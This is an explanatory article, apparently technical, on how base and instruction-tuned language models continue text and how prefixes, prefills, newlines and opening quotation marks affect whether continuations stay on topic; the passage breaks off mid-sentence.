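# Prompt prefixes for on-topic continuations in base and instruction-tuned language models

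## How do base and instruction-tuned models continue a text?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some words, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A program then picks one piece, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Developers often release such a model in two versions. The base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The instruction-tuned model is the base model trained further to answer requests, usually in a chat format. Post-training covers all training after the first stage: instruction tuning, preference training (on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning (on scores for the model's own outputs).

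Researchers compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version to learn how post-training changed features such as its reasoning, biases or prose. Often they want both versions to continue the same text, but the two tend to continue it in different ways. The usual fix is a small addition to the prompt. The tuned model gets an instruction prefix, a fixed request such as "Complete the sentence:" in front of every test text, while the base model gets an opening cue, an unfinished mark or phrase such as an opening quotation mark. Both are meant to produce an on-topic continuation, which is generated text that carries on the subject of the given text and does not start another document, list item or question.

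### One token at a time

Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or special control symbols. Gemma 4, a family of open models, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 of them, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). At each step the network takes in the prompt (the text the experimenter supplies) plus everything generated so far, and returns a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. As *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) sets out, the softmax function then turns the scores into a probability distribution:

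$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A model adds each token it generates to the "text so far". If a base model happens to write "2." after its first sentence, everything it writes later continues a numbered list.

The network outputs a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and there are several ways to choose a token from it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A setting called temperature adjusts the distribution before the draw. The program divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so lower temperatures make the most probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Top-p sampling restricts the draw to the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Guilt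 by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) measured how irrelevant words in a prompt sway the output at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1, with p at 0.9 and ten responses per prompt.

### What a base model has to go on

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the network's weights to give higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. This text is mostly web pages, with some textbooks, academic papers and code, and it has no labels that identify a document as a story or a quiz. The prompt is therefore a base model's only evidence of what kind of document it is continuing.

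*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this a formal shape. Each document comes about in two steps: nature draws a hidden variable $\theta$, the task or intent behind the text, and then draws the document from a distribution that depends on $\theta$. An ideal predictor of such documents has to average over every intent that the prompt $x$ leaves open. For a continuation $y$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, \theta).$$

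Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fragment "He likes yellow. He works as a" has a 50% chance of coming from a story, 30% from a language worksheet and 20% from a list of test sentences. Once the sentence is complete, an unrelated new item follows with probability 1% in the story, 80% in the worksheet and 90% in the list. The overall chance of leaving the subject is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 42.5%, even though a story is the most likely source. An opening cue helps by shifting the weights $p(\theta \mid x)$ toward documents that stay on one subject. A newline also shifts the weights, but often toward documents that change subject.

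Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, supplied the missing evidence in the most direct way, by stating it in the prompt. The prompt began with a paragraph introducing a transcript between a helpful bot and a human, followed by a request for a synonym for "bright" and the label for the bot's turn. Four sizes of GPT-2, an old base model, produced output such as empty speaker labels and question marks. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which is newer and smaller than the two largest of them, gave a passable answer, then wrote the human's next question, as a transcript would. When Thomas supplied a second question himself, about an antonym, the model answered it and moved on to the difference between reality and fiction. This result comes from one small model with greedy decoding, so it doesn't show how often such drift happens, but it does show that a base model can continue the right kind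 of document and still leave the topic.

### What instruction tuning changes

The tuned model still predicts next tokens. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, describe what is different about the training. The data are pairs, each a user's request and a target response. A chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark the user's and the assistant's turns, joins each pair into one sequence. And the loss, the penalty that training reduces, counts only the response. For a request $P$ and a response of $n$ tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, it is

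$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(r_j \mid P, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1}).$$

Instruction tuning trains a model to predict the response given the request, but not to predict the request itself. During tuning, the model therefore gets a lot of practice replying to a user's text and none continuing it.

Response-only loss is conventional but may not be the best choice. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models, varying how much request and response tokens counted toward the loss. The conventional setting did not give the best average over five benchmarks for any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best settings beat it by about 6.55% on average, and many of them gave request tokens some weight. Giving request tokens some weight also trains the model a little to write the user's side.

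A tuned model learns to end its responses because the training loss also covers the last token of each response. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) ends every target response with an end-of-text marker. In its classification tasks, the loss covers only about two tokens per example, the label and the marker, so roughly half of the training signal concerns stopping.

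Base models can also stop, but they do so at the end of a document rather than the end of a reply. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, a guide to that model family's prompt formats, lists an end-of-text token that only the base models generate and a separate end-of-turn token for a finished reply. Gemma 4 has the same split. Documents rarely end after one sentence, so a base model will usually keep writing after a single sentence about a man who likes yellow.

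Each tuned model has its own chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation shows two chat models that are built on the same Mistral base but use different control tokens, and says that using the wrong tokens makes performance drastically worse. Leaving the template out does less harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first Gemma models, says that unformatted input can still produce coherent text, but that it is out of distribution (unlike anything in the tuning data) and is likely to produce worse text.

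Many base models have no chat template. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) notes this of the pretrained Gemma-3-4B. Qwen's base models do come with one, as Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* points out, but they may not have learned to use it. For example, in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish.

Instruction tuning does all this with comparatively little data. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), which describes tuning the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, reports 5.9 trillion tokens for general pretraining and about 2.15 million samples for instruction tuning. Even at a thousand tokens a sample, the instruction data would be less than a thousandth the size of the pretraining text.

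### One fragment, two failures

The fragment about yellow comes from Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, who gave it to GPT-4o, a tuned model, and got "school bus driver". A base model might complete it just as well and then keep going. An invented example:

> painter. She likes blue. She works as a nurse. They like green. They work as

The first word is a perfectly good answer. The rest has settled into a worksheet.

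A tuned model receives the fragment inside its template, and there the fragment is no longer the end of the text. After "He works as a" come the end-of-turn token and the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Whatever the model generates next begins a new message. Two invented replies:

> It looks like your sentence was cut off. What would you like me to help with?

> Liking yellow doesn't tell us much about a person's job, but he could be a florist or a designer!

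These are reasonable replies to a half-finished message but useless as continuations. The second is also counterproductive for Gonen and colleagues' purpose, since it repeats the word whose influence they wanted to measure.

Base models can drift off topic, and instruction-tuned models can reply to a text instead of continuing it. Gonen and colleagues cut every output after the first full stop, partly because Llama models tend to add unrelated sentences. Half of their Llama models were base and half were tuned, and they do not separate the two, so this is only weak evidence that base models drift. The evidence for tuned models is firmer. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash replied conversationally in roughly a third of responses, even when "Complete the sentence:" came before the text. One reply began "This is a trick question! Horses don't eat food the way humans do".

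The same study shows the shift in next-word probabilities. The researchers added up the probabilities of "she" and "he" after sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." Base models gave usable numbers, but tuned models gave these words so little probability that the researchers excluded those models. They suspect that the chat template moves the probability onto structural tokens.

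A stopping rule is a condition under which the experimenter's program ends or trims the output. The program can cut at the first full stop, at a token limit (Thomas used 23 for GPT-2, Chen and colleagues 100), or at an end-of-text or end-of-turn token. Cutting at the first full stop can completely hide the base model's failure, because only "painter" is left of the invented worksheet. This is enough when the experiment needs one word, but not when it needs a paragraph. It also cannot fix the tuned model's replies, which go wrong from the first token.

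### Two kinds of prefix

Another way to get a continuation from a tuned model is to write the start of its answer, called a prefill. The experimenter places the first tokens in the assistant's turn, leaves that turn open, and lets the model continue from there. In Hugging Face's example, the user asks for JSON, a data format, and the prefill is the opening of a JSON record, so the model fills in the record instead of starting a message about it. If the prefill is "He likes yellow. He works as a", the next token is the next word of the sentence. In models that write out reasoning before they answer, a prefill in the answer closes the reasoning block before generation starts. The experimenter then changes where the text begins and also removes the reasoning the model would normally do.

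"Prefix" can mean an instruction prefix or a prefill. An instruction prefix, such as "Complete the sentence:", comes before the prompt in the user's turn, while a prefill begins the answer in the assistant's turn. Training makes the boundary between these turns important for a tuned model. A base model has no such boundary, so the instruction, test text and opening cue form a single string, and the model continues from its end.

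An experimenter who sends the raw fragment to both models has therefore given them different tasks. The base model gets a document to continue, while the tuned model gets a message to answer or, without the chat template, an input unlike its tuning data. Giving each model a prompt that suits it makes the tasks more similar, but the models then differ in elicitation as well as training. Elicitation covers everything the experimenter chooses in order to draw out a behaviour (prompt, format, prefill, sampling and stopping rule). *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* has this problem. On questions inviting introspection, the word "philosophy" appeared at a rate of 34% for the tuned Qwen3-1.7B and under 9% for the base model, but the tuned model had chat-formatted prompts while the base model had raw text beginning "Answer the following question." The paper acknowledges that the comparison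 mixes post-training with the handling of the template. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) removes part of the difference by adding a run in which the tuned model gets the base model's phrasing, but that run keeps the chat template, so the format still differs.

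## Why do base models change topic after a newline?

In the text of a web page, a newline can separate two paragraphs of an article, an article from the headline of the next one, or two exercises on a worksheet. Pretraining data includes all of these cases, so after a newline a base model gives some probability to every kind of line that followed similar breaks in its training text, including many unrelated to the line before.

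After a newline, whether generated by the model or already at the end of the prompt, the next token is sampled from a distribution that includes the first words of headlines, reader comments and new exercises, as well as the next sentence of the same text. Sampling sometimes picks one of these other openings, which changes the topic. The new topic tends to stay because a headline, for example, is usually followed by its article.

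Researchers have studied several steps in this explanation. They have classified the lines of web text, edited training text to see how a model's output changes, and looked inside the network for information about the coming paragraph. None of the studies below compares how often a base model changes subject at a newline and in the middle of a line, so the explanation as a whole is an inference from the evidence for its parts.

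The model generates a newline like any other token. *Paragraph Segmentation Revisited* (2025) uses this to divide speech transcripts into paragraphs. At the end of each sentence, a program compares the probability of plain punctuation with that of punctuation followed by a double newline, and inserts a break if the second is higher. Some models, such as Gemma 3, have a separate token for the double newline, while others, such as Llama 3, have a single token for a full stop followed by a double newline. For models with the combined token, a prompt that ends in a plain full stop is slight evidence that the paragraph continues, because at the end of a paragraph the training text would have had the combined token.

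### What follows a line break in web text

Web pages are written in HTML, which marks headings, paragraphs, list items and menu entries as separate elements. A program that extracts plain text removes these marks and usually puts each element on its own line. The same newline then separates every kind of element, so the text no longer marks which line was a heading and which was a paragraph.

Extraction programs also try to leave out menus and other clutter, with mixed success. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) describes how three large training sets get their text. C4 takes plain text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, while RefinedWeb and FineWeb run the extractor trafilatura on the original HTML. RefinedWeb's developers still found many documents "interlaced with undesirable lines". FineWeb drops a document if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than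 30 characters, so a page with 60% of its lines that short can pass this filter.

To see what remained in FineWeb after such filters, Henriksson and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label every line in 20,000 of its documents. The labels fell into nine groups:

| Kind of line | Share of 328,472 lines |
|---|---|
| Clean | 86.24% |
| Formatting, style and errors | 4.00% |
| Bibliographical references and citations | 2.67% |
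| Promotion and spam | 2.23% |
| Contact and identification details | 1.19% |
| Navigation and interface elements | 1.01% |
| Technical specifications and metadata | 1.00% |
| Legal and administrative text | 0.91% |
| Offensive or inappropriate content | 0.74% |

Two human annotators checked 726 of the lines and mostly agreed with the labels (an average kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the labels concern quality, so the 14% of lines that are not clean can't be used as the rate of topic change. That 14% includes offensive lines and clumsy sentences with formatting errors, and a clumsy sentence can still stay on topic. The rest, about 9% of all lines, are references, advertising, contact details, menus, metadata or legal notices, which are more likely to interrupt a text. A clean line can also start the next news story or exercise, so the table doesn't measure how often the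 subject changes from one line of web text to the next.

There is better evidence that a base model reproduces what follows a break in its training text. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made a model change topic by editing its training data. They replaced the existing uses of "okay" with other text, then replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in short question-and-answer documents. When an Olmo-3-7B model trained on this data was given a problem followed by a new paragraph beginning "Okay,", it wrote another question instead of solving the problem.

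### Where one document ends and another begins

Training text also contains boundaries between whole documents. Developers train on sequences of a fixed length, often thousands of tokens, but web documents vary in length. Developers usually pack documents to avoid padding short ones with empty tokens. They join the documents end to end, with an end-of-text token between them, and cut the result into equal pieces. One piece of 4,096 tokens might hold the last 900 tokens of a recipe, an end-of-text token, a news story of 2,500 tokens, another end-of-text token and the first 694 tokens of a forum thread.

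The network uses earlier tokens to predict the next one through an operation called attention. Unless the developers add a mask that blocks attention between documents in the same sequence, the recipe can affect predictions about the news story. OpenAI trained GPT-3 without such a mask, while Meta trained Llama 3 with one.

Packing several documents into one training sequence is a weak explanation for topic changes at an ordinary newline, unless the developer joined the documents with newlines alone. Without a mask between documents, the model sees many complete changes of subject, but each follows an end-of-text token, so the model should learn to expect a new subject after that token rather than after a newline. With a mask, the model can't see the earlier document, so it has no change of subject to learn from. A more likely source is a single web page that contains several texts, such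 as a blog's front page with ten unrelated posts, because extraction turns the page into one document with only newlines between the posts.

This reasoning is based on the procedure, not on an experiment. To test it, researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without the mask and count how often each changes topic after a newline.

### GPT-2 and the end of a paragraph

In *Semantics of the Unwritten*, an early study of how paragraph ends and document ends interact, Bai, Shi and colleagues (2020) asked whether GPT-2 models write better text if they learn to mark the end of each paragraph. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a narrower set of texts) with several layouts. One ran all the paragraphs together, some put a separator between paragraphs, and others put an end-of-paragraph token after every paragraph, including the last.

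The first experiment fine-tuned a Chinese model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,615 school essays about people. The model's pretraining had included no markers for paragraph or document ends. After fine-tuning without paragraph marking, 76% of generated essays reached an end-of-text token, compared with 90% with separators and 93% with end-of-paragraph tokens. Four readers compared outputs from 50 samples. Excluding ties, they judged the essays with separators more relevant to the topic than the unmarked ones in 57% of comparisons, and those with end-of-paragraph tokens more relevant than the unmarked ones in 55%. The margins are small, but there is no sign here that marking paragraphs pushes a model off topic. However, Bai and colleagues noticed that the paragraphs in a marked text were more independent of one another than those of a human writer.

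The second experiment is more relevant to newlines. It used the smallest English GPT-2 and 199,083 stories from Reddit. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured the model's perplexity for the end-of-text token at the point where each test story ended. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a model just as uncertain. It was about 103 when the story stopped at its last word and about 26,500 when a newline followed that word, so GPT-2 gave the end of the document almost no probability after a newline.

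This suggests one reason why base models change topic when a text is complete. After a newline, the model is very unlikely to end the document, so it writes another line, and if the old subject is finished, that line may well start a new one. The evidence comes from one small, old model. Some quirk of the set-up may also have inflated the figures for newlines, since fine-tuning on stories that ended in a newline only lowered the perplexity to about 20,500, whereas a newly added end-of-paragraph token brought it down to 2.3.

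### What the network encodes at a double newline

At every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations, which attention can make available at later tokens. If the activations at a newline already encode the next paragraph's topic, that topic is partly determined before the model generates the paragraph's first word.

Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) tested this with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*. For each of 20 topic pairs, they had the model write 50 texts, each with a paragraph on one topic followed by a paragraph on the other. They saved the activations at the double newline between the paragraphs, copied them into a second run whose prompt contained only a double newline, and let that run continue. Then they compared the new text with the original second paragraph by measuring the distance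 between their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. A distance of 0 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

Without the copied activations, the average distance was 0.97, so the texts were essentially unrelated. With them, it was 0.21. Part of this drop is unsurprising, because the copied activations include those of the last layer, which almost entirely determine the next token. The researchers therefore also gave the blank run the first one or two tokens of the original paragraph. One token reduced the distance to 0.62 and two reduced it to 0.30, which was still higher than with the copied activations. The double newline thus carried more information about the coming paragraph than that paragraph's first two tokens did. In looser trials with more complicated topics, it carried only part of the topic. For example, a paragraph on alternative energy storage became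 one on alternative energy sources.

In a follow-up, *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked at when this information appears by copying activations from tokens just before, at and just after the break, again in Gemma 2. The resulting texts had an average similarity to the second topic of 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it, so the information appears quite suddenly. To test whether the newline token itself was responsible, they replaced other nearby tokens with double newlines. Similarity was 0.45 five tokens before the real break and 0.31 five tokens after it, compared with 0.62 at the break itself. They concluded that a newline can trigger the information about the next paragraph in some cases, but not generally.

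Both experiments provide limited evidence about topic changes in base models because their prompts explicitly asked for a named second topic, which gave the model a definite next subject to encode. When a base model continues a fragment without such a request, the activations at the newline may reflect a mixture of possible subjects, and sampling would then determine which one appears.

Models do not store every kind of plan at a newline. Two studies tested whether models use the newline between lines of verse to plan the rhyming word that ends the next line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that replacing the activations at the newline changed the rhyme in the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, but not in smaller Gemma 3 models or in Llama 3 models of any size from 1 to 70 billion. Replacing the activations at the last word of the previous line changed the rhyme in much smaller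 models. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), interventions at the newlines in Gemma and Llama models never raised the probability of the target word, although the same intervention at the final token of the prompt did. These results do not contradict the findings on topics, because a rhyme depends on one earlier word that attention can still reach. But claims about what a newline encodes have to specify the model and the kind of information.

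### Five newlines

Even a moderate chance of leaving the subject at each newline adds up over a longer text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every newline carries a 30% chance of a new topic, whatever came before. A text with one newline then stays on topic with probability 70%, and a text with two newlines with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. With five newlines the figure is

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17.$$

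Only about one text in six would still be on its original subject. This matters when experimenters ask a base model for several paragraphs, and is one reason some experimenters end the output at the first newline.

The assumption that every newline carries the same risk is probably wrong. If $h_i$ is the chance of leaving the subject at newline $i$, given that the text has stayed on it so far, the chance of staying on topic through $n$ newlines is

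$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - h_i).$$

The $h_i$ should fall as the text goes on, because each newline that passes without a change is evidence about the kind of document. Take the invented fragment from the previous section, which came from a story, a worksheet or a list of test sentences with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and suppose that each sentence ends in a newline. The chance of leaving the subject at any newline is then 1%, 80% or 90%, and at the first newline 42.5% overall. If the text stays on its subject, it is now much more likely to be a story: the probability rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.99 / 0.575, or 86%. The chance of leaving at the second newline is therefore only about 12%, and at the third about 3%. Over five newlines the text stays on topic with probability

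$$0.5 \times 0.99^5 + 0.3 \times 0.2^5 + 0.2 \times 0.1^5 \approx 0.48.$$

If the risk of changing topic had stayed at its initial 42.5% for all five newlines, the chance of staying on topic throughout would have been 6%. If the risk also falls with each newline in real models, most of it comes at the first one or two newlines after a short prompt.

One experiment is consistent with this explanation, though it was not designed to test it. In *Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026), the base model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base continued each of ten one-sentence story openings for 4,500 tokens. In one condition, a program inserted a double newline every 300 tokens. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, scored passages from 0 to 10 for how unexpected they were given the preceding text. The average was 1.47 with the inserted breaks and 1.60 without them, which is not a detectable difference. When the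 program inserted a short phrase that opened a new subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," the average rose to 2.90.

A bare paragraph break therefore had little effect on a text that was already hundreds of tokens long. This is evidence against the claim that newlines reliably make base models change topic. It is weaker evidence about the first newline after a short fragment, when the kind of document is still unclear. The experiment also measured surprise instead of topic, and it tested only the effect of extra newlines, because the model could write its own in both conditions.

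In *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025) theoretically analysed a model with a single attention layer, trained on two topics. They represented a topic as a set of graphs that rank tokens by priority, given the last token of the input. They proved that the model can leave the input's topic only if some lower-priority token occurs more often in the input than any of the topic's highest-priority tokens. If high-priority tokens are more common, the chance of a topic change goes to zero as the input grows.

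In a further test on 100 scientific papers, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 each continued the first 10 to 150 words of an abstract twice, once with added excerpts from that paper and once with added excerpts from an unrelated paper. The two continuations tended to be more alike when the opening was longer, so the unrelated excerpts had less influence.

This situation differs from that of a base model at a newline. The larger models in the experiment were chat models, and no test varied the line breaks. The theory also assumes that the next token already appears in the input, so it doesn't cover a headline about something entirely new. Still, the result is compatible with the five-newline example, because a longer text on one subject may lower the risk of a topic change at each newline, while more newlines create more opportunities for one.

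### Drift and repetition

A model can also lose its subject within a single line, as in the previous section's invented worksheet about colours and jobs. In gradual drift, each sentence follows reasonably from the one before, but the last has little to do with the first. *Drift No More?* (2025) sets up a version of this in chat. The model is first asked for three formal bullet points totalling 100 to 200 words. Each later turn pushes mildly the other way, for example by requesting a slightly more conversational tone or a personal anecdote, so no single turn marks the change. An experimenter can detect an abrupt change by comparing neighbouring lines, but detecting drift requires comparing each part of a text with its beginning.

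Repetition is a separate problem. When Ono Filho blocked the end-of-text token and let the base model run on with no other help, it fell into loops within a few hundred tokens. One output repeated "Highly recommended." for two thousand tokens. In 67% of the passages, at least half of the 12-token sequences had occurred earlier in the same output. Penalizing recently used tokens cut this share to 27%. Because a loop keeps using the same words, a study that scores only similarity to the prompt could count it as staying on topic. Ending the output at the first newline would not remove a loop that runs within one line.

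## How does an opening quotation mark keep a base model on topic?

In edited prose, an opening quotation mark nearly always has a closing mark some words or sentences later, and everything in between usually belongs to one speaker. A base model trained on such prose should give high probability to words that carry on an unfinished utterance. An experimenter can exploit this by adding a single character in front of the test text:

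> "He likes yellow. He works as a

After an opening quotation mark, the most likely next tokens are ones that continue what somebody is saying. A newline becomes less likely, because quoted speech rarely contains a line break. When the speech is complete, the model will probably generate a closing quotation mark, and the experimenter's program can stop generation there.

Without an opening quotation mark, a base model tends to keep writing after a good answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) traces this tendency in one base model to training that never rewarded it for predicting an end token where generation should stop. Adding the mark avoids this problem because ordinary prose contains many examples of where quotations end.

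A closed span can have the opposite effect. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that base models often returned nothing when coding prompts ended with a closing code fence, the row of marks that ends a block of code, probably because the fence looked like the end of the document. The researchers had to remove the fences by hand.

### Before the text or at the end of the prompt

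A mark in front of the test text makes that text the beginning of a quotation, and the model continues the text itself. A mark at the end of the prompt leaves the test text outside the quotation and starts a new one:

> He likes yellow. He works as a painter. His sister said, "

Here the model writes a second text, which may be about the painter or about something unrelated, such as dinner. This position suits tasks that ask for a new sentence related to a given one. It doesn't suit a fragment that breaks off mid-sentence, because a quotation mark after "He works as a" would probably introduce a nickname or an ironic job title, such as "colour consultant".

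### Five newlines inside a quotation

In the earlier example, every newline carried a 30% chance of a new topic, so a text with five newlines stayed on its subject only 17% of the time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance inside an open quotation is 5%. The figure rises to

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

If the mark also reduces the number of newlines from five to two, it rises to 0.95², or 90%.

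The mark is also evidence about the kind of document. The fragment about yellow came from a story, a worksheet or a list of test sentences with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Say that such a sentence follows an opening quotation mark in 20% of the stories, 2% of the worksheets and 1% of the lists. Given the mark, the probability of a story is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.01} \approx 0.93.$$

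The chance of leaving the subject at the first newline drops from 42.5% to about 7%, and the chance of staying on it through five newlines rises from 48% to 88%.

But this depends on stories using the mark more often than the other documents do, and lists of test sentences often have quotation marks around each sentence. If 60% of the lists did, a list would become the most likely source, and the chance of leaving the subject at the first newline would be about 50%, which is worse than with no mark. A program that stops at the closing mark would still stay on topic, because the subject of such a list changes only after that mark. Stopping there may therefore do more to keep the model on topic than the change in probabilities does.

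### Ruling out the wrong continuations

The principle behind the device goes back to Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021). They pointed out that the output distribution of GPT-3, an early large base model, covers the ways any person could continue a prompt, rather than the ways one particular person would. A good prompt should therefore be consistent with the continuation the experimenter wants and inconsistent with the others.

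Their example is a request to translate a French sentence into English, with the sentence on the same line. The model's most common failure is to write another French sentence. Adding a newline after the French makes English more likely, as does asking for a translation of "this French sentence" or putting the sentence in quotation marks. None of these is fully reliable, since a French passage can run over several lines or contain dialogue. They preferred to put the label "French:" before the sentence and the label "English:" on a new line after it, so that almost any sensible continuation is a translation.

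The newline helps in this example because the experimenter wants the text to switch from one language to the other. The quotation marks are closed, so they separate the source text from the rest of the prompt. Leaving a quotation mark open applies the same principle, but Reynolds and McDonell did not propose it.

They did measure the labels' effect on translation, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with reference translations. On the larger of two GPT-3 models, the labels alone scored 33.3, against 18.7 for OpenAI's original prompt without examples and 27.9 for that prompt with ten examples. On the smaller model, the scores were 23.5, 15.9 and 25.1, in the same order. So a better format improved scores roughly as much as ten solved examples did, at least for this one pair of languages.

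### Who uses the mark?

Gonen and colleagues don't use an opening quotation mark, though one would fit naturally in their study, which gives unfinished sentences to both base and tuned models. They gave the GPT models the instruction "Complete the sentence:" because those models did the task better with it, and their paper describes no prefix or cue for the Llama models. Chen and colleagues, who followed the same approach two years later, also gave their base models the bare prompts.

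The missing cue matters for how to read the main comparison in Gonen and colleagues. They wrote 109 prompts, each containing an irrelevant concept such as "yellow", and paired each with a control prompt without the concept ("He works as a"). For each pair they measured whether the concept was closer in meaning to the test output or to the control output. A pair scores 1 if the test output is closer, 0 if the control output is, and 0.5 for a tie. The average, as a percentage, is the Leak-Rate, and 50% means no leakage. They sampled up to ten outputs per prompt at each of four temperatures. These are the results for the Llama models with one of their three similarity measures:

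| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 | 72.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 | 76.3 |

The tuned model leaks more in every pair, and the difference is statistically significant in all but Llama 2 13B. Gonen and colleagues suspect that tuning rewards more specific answers, and that such answers leak more.

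Drift from the topic could produce a similar pattern. An output unrelated to the prompt is equally likely to fall on either side, so it scores 50% on average. Suppose a base model's on-topic outputs have a Leak-Rate of 75%, and a fifth of its outputs are unrelated to the prompt. The measured rate is then 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50, or 70%, and the five-point gap looks like an effect of tuning. Cutting at the first full stop removes most drift, so drift can only explain the pattern if base models often leave the subject within the first sentence. It seems unlikely to account for the whole difference, but a second run with an opening cue would have shown whether it does.

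Schick and Schütze (2021) give the clearest published protocol in *Generating Datasets with Pretrained Language Models*. They used GPT-2 XL, a base model, to write pairs of sentences with known degrees of similarity. The prompt states a task, such as writing two sentences that mean the same thing. It then gives the first sentence in quotation marks after the label "Sentence 1:", and ends with "Sentence 2:" and an opening quotation mark. The model's sentence ends at the first quotation mark it generates. The model may not generate one within the 40-token limit, so the program makes up to five attempts to get two sentences.

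They also used the opening quotation mark for first sentences. They stopped each run at the closing mark, collected 15,000 first sentences, and put each one into a new prompt, because a model writing both sentences in a single run might never produce the label for the second.

The opening quotation mark gave Schick and Schütze sentences of the right form, but the content was often wrong. When they checked 100 sentence pairs by hand, only 47% of the pairs that should have meant the same thing did, and 41% of the pairs that should have been on completely different topics were still somewhat similar. One supposed paraphrase of "A plane is taking off." was "I want to be a pilot." These errors occurred even though the method also penalized words better suited to a different instruction.

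Other researchers have used different marks. Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, put texts and their rewritten versions in curly braces. Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and Jurafsky (2022), in *Prompt-and-Rerank*, compared ten pairs of delimiters on similar rewriting tasks, such as turning a positive review into a negative one. Their prompts ended with the opening delimiter, and all their models were base models. In one test with GPT-2 XL, the share of outputs in the requested style ranged from 49.5% to 60.5% depending on the pair. Quotation marks, parentheses, square brackets and curly brackets did consistently well on two sets of reviews. Suzgun and colleagues attributed this to how often these marks separate texts in the training data. Straight quotation marks were among the best, although Suzgun and colleagues had guessed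 that pairs with different opening and closing marks would work better.

Suzgun and colleagues had no condition without delimiters. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) removed quotation marks and question marks together, but its task was classification, so its results are little evidence about continuing a text. When the prompt's wording had nothing to do with the task, removing the marks substantially hurt two models' performance and made no difference to a third, T5. When the prompt gave sensible instructions, removing them improved T5's performance.

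No published experiment appears to have compared how often a base model stays on topic when given the same texts with and without an opening quotation mark. The argument that the mark helps is based on how base models are trained and on results with related cues. Testing it directly would need only a few hundred fragments, two prompts for each, and the same stopping rules in both conditions.

### Other opening cues

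The *Guide* to QSTN, a software package for giving surveys to language models, includes a small demonstration of two other cues. The prompt asks Qwen3-0.6B-Base how it would most enjoy spending a quiet afternoon and lists four lettered options. When the prompt ended after the options, the model wrote about the percentage of people choosing each one. When the prompt ended with "Answer: (", the model generated "A", and the program stopped at the closing parenthesis. The model also generated "A" when the prompt ended with "Participant response: <<" and the program was set to stop at ">>".

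This is the closest thing to a test of prompts with and without the cue, but it used a single question and a very small model, and the runs differed in their sampling settings. "A" was also the first option, so the cue may have led the model to output a letter without choosing between the options based on their content. QSTN warns that such prefixes guide a model but don't guarantee its output.

A speaker label works similarly. After a line that begins with a name and a colon, the most likely text is what that person says, and the next speaker's label can serve as the stopping point. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave base models each conversation in its natural format so that they would write a human speaker's next turn. The models still occasionally produced text that didn't belong in the conversation, so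 Kang and colleagues propose drawing several candidates from the base model and letting a tuned model pick one without rewriting it. This is risky when comparing the two model types, because the tuned model's choices then shape the base model's results.

Code offers stricter cues. A prompt can end with an opened JSON field, such as

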